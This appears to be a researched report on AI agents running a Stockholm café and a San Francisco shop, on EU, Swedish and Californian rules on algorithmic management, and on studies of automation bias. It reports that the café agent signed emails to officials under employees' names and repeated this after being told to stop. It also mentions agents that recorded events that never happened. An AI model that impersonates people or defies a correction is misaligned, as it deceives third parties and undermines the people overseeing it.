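Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. It also ordered 120 eggs, which the baristas could not cook because the kitchen had no stove. When they told Mona this, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes, although the menu consisted of sandwiches.

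Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window. She told Brooks that Mona completely forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. That would explain why Mona placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. A list of goods already on order, which any stock program can keep, would have prevented most of those orders.

The baristas ended up checking Mona's management decisions. Grzelczak persuaded Mona to stop having sandwiches made in advance, because they went bad before anyone bought them. He also asked for a sandwich fridge but got a cheaper cold plate. The staff often discovered a bad order only when it arrived, and by then they could only put it on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf of Mona's odder purchases that customers could see.

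The shelf is funny partly because Andon Labs guarantees the baristas' pay. Staff whose hours depend on the agent, or on an owner who is proud of buying it, have more reason to put the gloves out of sight and not mention them.

### From a busy fortnight to ten purchases a day

The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks, the period behind the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. According to Brooks, total sales were little more than $5,700 by May 11. If both figures are right, daily takings fell from about $330 to between $100 and $200 after the first curious visitors had come.

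Brooks reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000, and that much of the money had gone on setup. In June the café's screen showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000 (about $28,000). The two starting figures don't match, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money in between. The actual loss may also have been smaller than the screen suggested, since a landlord normally returns a deposit. But on the day Nextgov/FCW visited, the balance had dropped by 715 kronor before lunch, and if it fell by that much each day, the remaining money would have lasted less than four weeks.

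The café was still open and losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's token costs, the charge for the text the model reads and writes, equaled or exceeded revenue. A human manager's wages would have exceeded revenue by far more. The café's main problem is a lack of customers. It is hard to say how much of that is due to Mona, though missing buns may have put some customers off.

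### Mistakes that landed on other people

Some of Mona's errors cost people who had never agreed to deal with an AI agent.

| Who was affected | What Mona did | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Sent repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel its own orders | Charge for changes or drop the customer |
| Police | Applied for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen | Send the application back, then process it again |
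| Alcohol licensing officials | Wrote to them under the names of Andon Labs employees | Deal with the emails, unaware of who wrote them |
| Customers | Missed bakery deadlines, so sandwiches came off the menu | Go elsewhere |

Willison (2026) argues that such experiments steal time from people who have not opted in, and that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects others. His case is strongest for the officials, because a public authority has to process what it receives, and other applicants wait longer as a result. A wholesaler can charge a troublesome customer more. Human café owners also submit poor drawings, but they have to spend an evening making each one, which limits how many they send.

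Mona signed emails to the licensing department with an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, and it did the same thing again under a different employee's name. The two employees might have had to explain to a regulator statements they had never made. An email system that fixed the sender's name and signature would have been harder to get around than the instruction, which left Mona able to sign any name.

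Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Mona's emails were sent before that date, but if an agent sent the same emails today, its developer would probably be in breach of the Act.

### If a customer gets food poisoning

Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. This could have happened if Mona had kept its policy of making sandwiches in advance and someone had eaten one with chicken that had stood too long.

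Under EU food law, the "food business operator" is the person or company responsible for meeting the legal requirements in a business under its control. The operator may not sell unsafe food, must be able to name the supplier of every ingredient, and must withdraw food it has reason to think unsafe and inform the authorities. The company behind the café is the operator. Mona filled in the registration but cannot hold that role.

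The customer would claim compensation from the same company. Under Swedish product liability law, the manufacturer of an unsafe product must pay for injuries the product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful, and a café that makes a sandwich is its manufacturer. The customer would have to prove that this sandwich caused the illness, which is difficult. If the chicken was already contaminated when it was delivered, its producer may also be liable. The barista who served the sandwich is unlikely to have to pay, because Swedish law holds employees liable for negligence at work only in exceptional circumstances.

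Under a new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, software counts as a product. If a defective AI agent gives storage instructions that make someone ill, its developer can be liable to that person alongside the café, and no contract with the café can remove that liability. The directive does not cover the café's lost trade or wasted stock, so the owner still depends on the vendor's terms for those losses.

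Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* raises a similar question about an injured employee. Swedish law makes the employer responsible for preventing accidents. A company can delegate safety tasks to a manager who has the authority, knowledge and resources for them, and the manager may then face prosecution for neglecting them. Nobody can prosecute Mona, so tasks left to it remain the responsibility of the people in charge of the company.

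### What the AI Act asks of an employer

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include:

- targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates;
- decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of work;
- allocating tasks on the basis of a person's behavior or characteristics;
- monitoring and evaluating how people perform and behave.

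Legislators' stated reasons were that such systems can affect careers and livelihoods, repeat old patterns of discrimination, and intrude on workers' privacy. The list would cover Mona's choice of baristas but not its napkin orders. Whether it covers scheduling depends on how the agent assigns shifts. An agent that fills a Saturday shift with whoever is free is probably outside the definition, but one that consults its notes on who has been absent is judging people by their behavior. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile individuals, and notes on each worker's reliability are likely to count as profiling.

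An employer that uses a high-risk system will have these duties:

| Duty | In a twelve-person café |
|---|---|
| Follow the vendor's instructions for use | Someone has to read them |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Usually the owner, who has the authority and may need the training |
| Keep the logs under the employer's control for at least six months | Check that the subscription allows the café to export them |
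| Inform workers and their representatives before first use at work | Tell the staff before the agent starts rating them |
| Tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them | Applicants as well as staff |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the vendor if it poses a serious risk | Have a way to run the rota without it |

Six months is a short time to keep evidence about staff. If the café warns someone in January and dismisses them in September, the log of the warning may be gone. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

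These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for employment uses because the technical standards that developers need were late. The delay spares small firms from buying products before anyone knows how to certify them, but it leaves workers without these protections for another sixteen months. Systems on the market by then come under the rules only after a significant change in design. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model, as Andon Labs did with Mona, is such a change.

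The Act applies to employers of every size. Most of its relief for small firms, such as simpler technical documents and priority access to supervised testing, helps companies that develop AI. An employer benefits mainly from a lower ceiling on fines. The fine for breaching the duties in the table can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small and medium-sized firms the lower figure is the limit. A café with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000.

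A small firm could take on much heavier duties by accident. An owner who sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, when its vendor did not supply it for employment decisions, may count as the *provider* of a high-risk system. Providers must manage the system's risks, document it, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it. No café could reasonably do that, so it is safer to buy a tool that the vendor sells for hiring. Andon Labs, which built Mona and also employs the baristas, would have a provider's duties as well as an employer's.

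### Dismissal and working hours in Sweden

Swedish employment law already protects employees at Andon Café more strongly than the AI Act will. The Employment Protection Act applies to firms of any size and requires "objective reasons" for dismissing a permanent employee, either redundancy or the employee's own conduct. A dismissal for conduct requires a sufficiently serious breach, and the employer should normally have made clear that the job was at risk. The employer must also consider moving the employee to other work.

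The employer must tell the employee at least two weeks before giving notice of dismissal, and must also inform the local union if the employee belongs to one. Either can then ask for a meeting. The notice must be in writing, explain how to contest it, and give the employee at least a month before the job ends. As a rule, the employer may not rely only on events it has known about for more than two months. Collective agreements can change some of these rules, and an employer can end a trial period of up to six months without objective reasons.

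Luna's patchy records and mixed messages to the late employee in San Francisco would have weakened an employer's case under these rules. The two-month limit also raises a problem specific to AI agents, which can record misconduct long before any human learns of it. If Mona logs a barista's lateness in March and no human reads the log until June, it seems fairer to treat the employer as having known since March, because the employer chose to manage through Mona, but the point is untested.

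In a redundancy, Swedish law generally protects the employees who have worked there longest, though an employer may exempt up to three people it considers especially important. An agent that recommended dismissing a barista only because they were the least productive would apply the wrong test.

Mona's midnight Slack messages are harder to classify. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), a machine-written database entry, lists them as a breach of the "right to disconnect". It also lists mishandled leave and demands for money, as Mona had asked baristas to buy supplies with their own credit cards. Sweden has no general right to disconnect, but it does require employers to give staff at least 11 hours' rest in most 24-hour periods and to guard against working hours that damage health. A message that can wait until morning probably breaks neither rule.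 The 5 a.m. delivery that brought a barista in on his day off is more likely to have broken one. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that Swedish labor inspectors had examined the café and it had passed, but he did not say what they had checked.

### A European law for every workplace

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on dismissals, but it does not cover most cafés, though GDPR Article 22 does apply to them. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to close this gap with a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Under the Parliament's proposal, a human would have to make decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay, and workers would have the right to be informed about the systems and to have important decisions reviewed. Employers could not use the systems to monitor emotions or private conversations.

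The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose such a law. The Commission has consulted unions and employers on algorithmic management as part of a planned Quality Jobs Act, which it scheduled for the end of 2026. Employers' organizations argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and national labor law already cover the subject, and that a fourth set of rules would burden small firms most. They have a point about the number of rules, but the AI Act mainly regulates how developers build a system and how employers operate it, and does not require a human to decide whether to dismiss someone. Sweden's procedure comes closer to ensuring that, because if a barista asks to talk, someone from the company has to meet them before the notice goes out.

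## California's law against dismissal by software alone

Employment in California is "at will", as in most of the United States, so either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason. An employer doesn't have to meet an employee or give a reason before dismissing them. The No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, leaves that rule in place but prohibits employers from dismissing someone because an AI agent recommended it, unless a person has checked the recommendation. The act takes effect on July 1, 2027.

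*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state bans employers from relying on software alone, although some regulate decisions based mainly on it.

### A veto and a narrower bill

State senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt was SB 7, which passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9 in September 2025, according to Law360. It already contained the core of the present law. Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) describes a ban on relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If the employer relied primarily on the system, a person had to review its output and gather other evidence. But SB 7 also required employers to notify workers before using such systems and barred them from using customer ratings as the main input.

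Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought customer ratings could be useful for rewarding good employees. According to HR Dive, he expected forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency to address other parts of the problem.

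McNerney's second bill, SB 947, left out the advance notice, the notice to job applicants and the limit on customer ratings. An early version let workers or their representatives sue, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*, a committee analysis. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers removed this right and later weakened several others.

| | Version of June 16, 2026 | Enacted law |
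|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |
| Human's task when reliance is primary | Investigate independently | Corroborate, if need be from the system's own data |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data, with the system's output and the vendor's name | A description of the data used |
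| Predicting behavior for employment decisions | Banned | No general ban |

The Assembly passed the final version 53 to 14 on August 30, and the Senate passed it 28 to 10 the next day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labor leaders had warned Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven.

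### Every employer, but only employees

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but the summary above it wrongly lists a right for workers to sue. The law defines an employer as any person who employs someone or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through others. The definition includes public bodies and labor contractors, so a café and the staffing agency that supplies its baristas could both count as their employers.

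The Act has no minimum headcount, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out. Unlike the main federal discrimination laws, it will apply in full to a firm of twelve or even a shop with one assistant. A company's owner is probably not personally liable, because California's wage rules define an employer in nearly the same words as the Act, and the state's supreme court held in *Martinez v. Combs* (2010) that this wording does not cover individuals who act for a company.

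Independent contractors lost their protection when lawmakers replaced "worker" with "employee". Most app drivers are contractors under California law, and Uber and Lyft both opposed the June version of the bill. The Act also excludes job applicants, though the state's hiring rules protect them. A union and an employer can agree to waive the Act, but only if the waiver is explicit and their agreement itself protects staff from algorithmic management.

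### Uses the Act forbids outright

Employers may not use an automated decision system to break labor, safety, employment or civil rights law. Such conduct is already illegal, so in practice the rule adds a penalty. If the café's AI agent schedules someone for seven days running and pays the last day at the normal rate, the café owes the overtime and has probably also violated the Act.

Employers also may not use a system to infer an employee's protected status, such as a disability or religion. An AI agent can do this without being asked, and unlike older scheduling software, it has a place to write the inference down. If it reviews three missed Saturdays and writes "possible chronic illness" in its notes, it has made a forbidden inference, even if nobody acts on the note.

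The last of these bans covers using a system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". At the café, tallying an employee's sick days could violate the ban if the agent then gave that employee fewer hours. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups of staff who may be open to organizing. Because the ban's wording joins prediction and adverse action with "and", an employer that buys the index but does nothing with it does not clearly violate the ban.

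Two companion laws restrict workplace surveillance. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The ban on inferring emotions could affect a small business such as a café, where the owner might ask an agent with access to the security cameras whether the staff look friendly. From January 1, 2027, that request could bring a penalty of up to $500 per violation. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an anonymous blog post, cites an employer guide for the starting date and penalty.

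### Solely, primarily or less

The Act bans sole reliance on software for discipline and dismissal. It permits primary reliance if a human corroborates the result and the employee gets a notice. Below that level it imposes neither duty. Neither "solely" nor "primarily" has a definition in the Act, so courts and the state's Labor Commissioner will have to supply one. Here is how the café might come out if its agent recommended dismissing the Saturday opener for lateness:

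| What happens | Likely reliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the dismissal letter itself | Sole | Unlawful |
| The owner taps "approve" without opening the file | Sole, or primary without corroboration | Unlawful |
| The owner checks the time records, finds that they support the agent, and agrees | Primary | Lawful, with notice |
| The owner has watched the lateness for weeks and counts the agent's view as one reason among several | Less than primary | No check or notice required |
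| The owner reads arrival times from an ordinary time clock | None | Outside the Act |

The law does not cover the time clock because the Act's definition of an automated decision system excludes calculators and databases. It covers the AI agent because the agent's output includes a recommendation.

The distinction between sole and primary reliance on software doesn't help an owner who just taps "approve". Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), written about a February draft, advised that clicking "approve" would probably not be enough. That advice should still hold, because corroborating a decision requires comparing it with some evidence.

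The boundary below "primarily" matters much more. An employer that relies on software less than "primarily" owes the employee nothing under these provisions, so it has an incentive to describe the software as a minor influence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) describes human verification as a requirement whenever employers use software to "assist" in these decisions, but the enacted text is narrower.

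One possible test is whether the employer would have made the same decision without the software. Another is which reasons mattered most in the final decision. The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose an agent flagged an employee's lateness, which the owner hadn't noticed, and the owner then found 17 late arrivals on the time clock. The owner would not have dismissed the employee without the agent, but was relying on the clock by the time of the decision. The Act concerns reliance on an *output* to *make* a decision, which fits the second test better.

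Under that reading, an owner who carefully corroborates a recommendation could claim that doing so reduced their reliance on it until it was no longer primary, and that they therefore owed no notice. Courts should reject this argument. The notice must state both that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated its output, so lawmakers plainly expected the two to occur together.

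The Act also shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once someone shows that a system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the Act. This helps only after a complaint, and an employee who gets no notice may never learn that there are grounds for one. The clause has a drafting fault too. It shifts the burden for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but omits termination, which it mentions a few words later. Some employer's lawyer will probably argue that the burden therefore does not shift in dismissal cases. The argument is weak, since dismissal for misconduct is the most serious form of discipline.

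### Corroboration, notice and data

A person may corroborate the decision with managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, which "may include relevant online customer reviews". An anonymous online complaint about a slow barista is weak evidence, and its author cannot answer questions as a witness could.

The larger weakness is that the reviewer is allowed to use the data the system used to produce its output instead. That makes some sense for a productivity score, because a person can see that the scanner was broken that day. But if an AI agent keeps its own notes, the reviewer could be using the agent's record of a warning to check its claim that it gave one. HurumoAI's agents filled their memories with events that had never happened, and this kind of check would have confirmed those events.

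The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Unlike the EU's Platform Work Directive, the Act sets no standard for the reviewer, so an owner could assign the review to a shift supervisor who has never seen the agent's instructions and is afraid to disagree.

The employer must give the employee the notice when it announces the decision. The notice must be a separate document, written in plain language and in the language the employer normally uses with staff. It must identify a contact person and mention the employee's right to a description of the data and the ban on retaliation. It does not have to explain why the system reached its result.

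On request, the employer must give "a meaningful, objective description of the employee's own data" that the system used, with other people's details made anonymous. The Act sets no deadline. An older California law may be more useful because it lets current and former employees inspect and copy their personnel records within 30 days of a written request. An agent's notes on someone's performance probably count as personnel records.

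### Who enforces it, and whether it will survive

The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but a court can also order damages, punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies. Employers may not retaliate against anyone who uses their rights under the Act.

Employees cannot sue under the Act itself, as McNerney's office confirms, but they may be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act. That law lets employees sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under the Labor Code, which includes the new Act. The new Act's text neither permits nor excludes such suits, so a court may have to decide. Otherwise, enforcement depends largely on the Labor Commissioner's office. The state auditor found in 2024 that the office was typically taking more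 than two years to decide a wage claim, although the legal limit is about four and a half months.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. When Newsom signed the Act, he criticized Trump for the absence of comprehensive federal rules, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a California employer should prepare for July 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

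### The Andon Market dismissal under the Act

If the Act had been in force in July 2026, when Andon Labs dismissed the habitually late employee at its San Francisco shop, it would have applied to Andon Labs as the formal employer. The recommendation from Luna, the AI manager, would have been an output of an automated decision system.

Andon Labs did not rely solely on Luna's recommendation, because its staff reviewed it and made the decision. Whether it relied primarily on the recommendation is a closer question. Andon Labs had left Luna to manage staff, waited for its recommendation before acting, and then announced publicly that an AI boss had fired a human. But its staff had raised the matter themselves and corrected Luna's first answer, which an employer that was mainly following the software would have accepted. On these facts, Andon Labs probably did not rely primarily on the recommendation,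 though it would have to prove this, and the Labor Commissioner would start with its announcement as evidence against it.

The earlier warnings would have been harder to defend. A formal warning is a disciplinary decision, especially when the handbook makes dismissal the next step. If Luna issued warnings without anyone at Andon Labs checking them, each one would have violated the ban on sole reliance. An owner who reviews dismissals but lets an AI agent issue warnings unchecked would also violate it.

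If Andon Labs had treated its reliance as primary, it would have needed evidence from outside Luna's notes:

| Ground for dismissal | Records to look for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Late for 17 of 23 shifts | The rota, camera images, the first sale of the day | Luna formally recorded only six |
| Earlier warnings | The messages as sent, with dates | Accounts conflict on what Luna sent |
| Snacks on the company card | Card statements and receipts | Luna may have allowed some purchases |
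| Leaving the shop floor | Camera images, colleagues' accounts | A still image shows only one moment |

A reviewer who read the messages would also have found Luna's reported remark about not worrying. If the recommendation left that out, the reviewer could reasonably have called it incomplete, and Andon Labs could not have used it. The company could still have dismissed the employee based on the camera images and card statements. The rule therefore stops an employer from dismissing someone on the software's recommendation alone, but does little to restrict an employer with good evidence of its own.

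The notice could have been short:

> Andon Labs relied primarily on an automated decision system, Luna, in deciding to end your employment. A person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. You can contact [name, email] for more information and to request a description of the data about you that the system used. Andon Labs may not retaliate against you for exercising these rights.

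The employee would not have learned from it that Luna first proposed a warning, or that Andon Labs' staff prompted the second answer. A description of the data might have listed the six recorded late arrivals, the warnings and the card purchases. Even that would have helped, because an employee who saw six late arrivals in the data and 17 in the explanation could have asked where the other 11 came from.

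### The unions' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argues that employers already let software make decisions that deprive people of income. In their letter to the Assembly committee, supporters cite a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder sells help with résumés and benefits from publicity, so the 12% figure is a rough indication at best.

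Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore is a better example. SmarterArticles recounts a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that its system issued warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that software dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override it. The warehouse dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year, out of some 2,500.

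Under the Act, a dismissal cannot go ahead until someone has checked it, whereas Amazon's override lets it go ahead if the supervisor does nothing. SmarterArticles therefore understates the Act's protection when it says the Act comes close to writing Amazon's override into law. The Act's more serious weakness is its penalty. At $500 each, 300 unlawful dismissals would cost $150,000, which Amazon would hardly notice unless a court added damages.

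Supporters also understate how much law existed before the Act. California's discrimination rules for automated decision systems had been in force for a year when Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for algorithmic management. The discrimination rules do not help an employee whom software dismisses by mistake but without discrimination, and the Act fills this gap.

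### The Chamber of Commerce's case

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the committee that the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk software, and that any misstep would mean costly litigation "for even the smallest of employers". CalChamber (2025) had estimated that SB 7 would cost up to $1 billion. That estimate does not apply directly to the new Act, because SB 7 regulated many more decisions and required advance notice even for simple scheduling programs.

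Complying with the enacted law should take a café owner little time. Suppose the café's agent recommends ten warnings and one dismissal in a year. If the owner spends 45 minutes on each warning and three hours on the dismissal, including the notices, the total is ten and a half hours, most of which a careful employer would spend anyway. The owner can also avoid the work by not using the agent for discipline, while still using it to order milk and fill shifts.

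The check and the notice apply to each disciplinary decision, not to each tool, so a firm that disciplines nobody has to do neither. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, counted the requirements per tool when she complained to the Guardian of "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool", according to SmarterArticles.

The objection about uncertainty is stronger. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, argued that the bill was too broad and would expose employers to litigation. A large company can pay a lawyer to advise on what "primarily" means, while a café owner has to guess. Sending a notice every time is the cautious choice, but it still carries risk because the notice states that the employer relied primarily on software. If that is untrue, the owner has given the employee a false account of the decision and perhaps evidence for a discrimination claim. Guidance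 from the Labor Commissioner with worked examples would remove much of this problem at little cost.

It also seems odd for a law to regulate dismissal based on a score but not dismissal on a whim. An owner who finds the rules tiresome may go back to personal impressions, which can be less fair than a consistent record. The unions can answer that a bad manager affects one workplace, while a faulty product can affect thousands at once. That answer is convincing for Amazon and for vendors with many customers, but less so for a café whose owner wrote the agent's instructions.

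The Act places no duties on vendors as such, even though a café may depend on its vendor to find out what data the agent used. CDF Labor Law advises employers to review their contracts for transparency and access to data, but that helps little when the vendor offers only standard terms. Requiring vendors to supply that information would have addressed part of the Chamber's concern for small employers. The coalition that wrote to the committee on those employers' behalf did not ask for this in its published objections. The coalition also included TechNet, an association of technology companies.

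## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch mistakes

California's new law lets an employer act on an AI agent's recommendation once a person has checked it, and the European rules on automated decisions also depend on capable reviewers. Lawmakers are assuming that a reviewer will usually notice when a recommendation is wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1990s, first with flight instruments and later with medical images and job applications. Reviewers often accepted the machine's wrong recommendations, even when the evidence against them was on the screen.

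### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. People may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice despite contradictory evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick observed both errors in an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students operated a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Both groups had gauges that were always correct. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time.

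Those were novices using 1990s software, but professionals make the same errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
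| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced reviewers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. All three groups also misclassified nearly a fifth of the images when the suggestion was right, so a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

### Reviewers of a biased hiring tool

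In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct racially biased hiring advice. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and got usable data from 528 of them, covering 1,526 trials. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from simulated software whose racial preference the researchers controlled.

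Since participants had to pick three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose two from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the estimated results were:

| Software's recommendations | Chance that a reviewer chose both white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Favored white candidates about as much as real language models did | 75% |
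| White candidates only | 90% |
| Favored the other group to the same moderate degree | 25% |
| The other group only | 9% |

With moderately biased software, the reviewers' preferences matched the software's almost exactly. People who rated the recommendations as poor still largely followed them, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

The four candidates were equally good, so accepting the software's choice never meant interviewing someone obviously worse, and the bias would have shown up only in a comparison of many trials. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer who reads one file at a time will let discrimination through, but weaker evidence that the same reviewer would reject a clearly better applicant on the software's recommendation.

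The published figures also come from the more careful participants. In 345 of the original 2,300 trials, or 15%, the participant picked the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials because the choice suggested the participant was not paying attention, but an employer can't exclude its inattentive reviewers.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory AI from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

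Automation bias may not explain this, because an early summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission research unit, says the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The unit's later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), stresses that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. Both summaries can be right if the overseers seldom followed either kind of advice. In that case, the overseers' own preferences were part of the problem and influenced their choices about as much with the AI as without it, so teaching them to distrust software would do little for the applicants.

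### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested how people use a modern AI assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they had just accepted a wrong answer.

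In a later experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether they were right. They did better overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced their accuracy. Few employers get feedback that quickly. If an owner approves an unfair warning to an employee, months may pass before anyone shows that it was unfair, and the employee may simply leave.

The experiment differs from reviewing an agent's work because participants solved a puzzle with a chatbot and could choose whether to ask for help. It is still relevant to an owner who asks an AI agent for its opinion before forming their own.

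### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate routine work and leave people to handle unusual cases, but people learn to handle unusual cases by doing routine work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same argument to AI.

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

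Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use findings of this kind to make the broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer." An AI agent produces plans, messages and records faster than a person can read them, so the person starts approving requests out of habit. Over time, the person loses track of what the agent is doing and loses the ability to judge it. Developers may then treat the approvals as a sign of success and train their agents on them, which would teach the agents to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept.

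Their paper reports no new data and relies on other researchers' studies, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They present the link to training as a possibility they have not observed. The slogan also combines two effects. An owner who stops writing the rota will get worse at writing rotas whether or not they review the agent's version, though careful review might preserve some of the skill.

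Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan that is already under way. Another objection is that agents should explain themselves better. They reply that people rarely study explanations and may trust a wrong answer more because it came with one. They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has shown this and current laws require oversight anyway. Their reply about adaptation is the least certain, because people have not supervised AI agents long enough for anyone to know how ten years of it would affect them.

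### Developers and scientists who check agents

Software developers have more practice at supervising AI agents than almost anyone. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. They set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, and they took shortcuts. Some treated code as correct if it passed its automated tests, and some assumed that an agent would do what its plan described.

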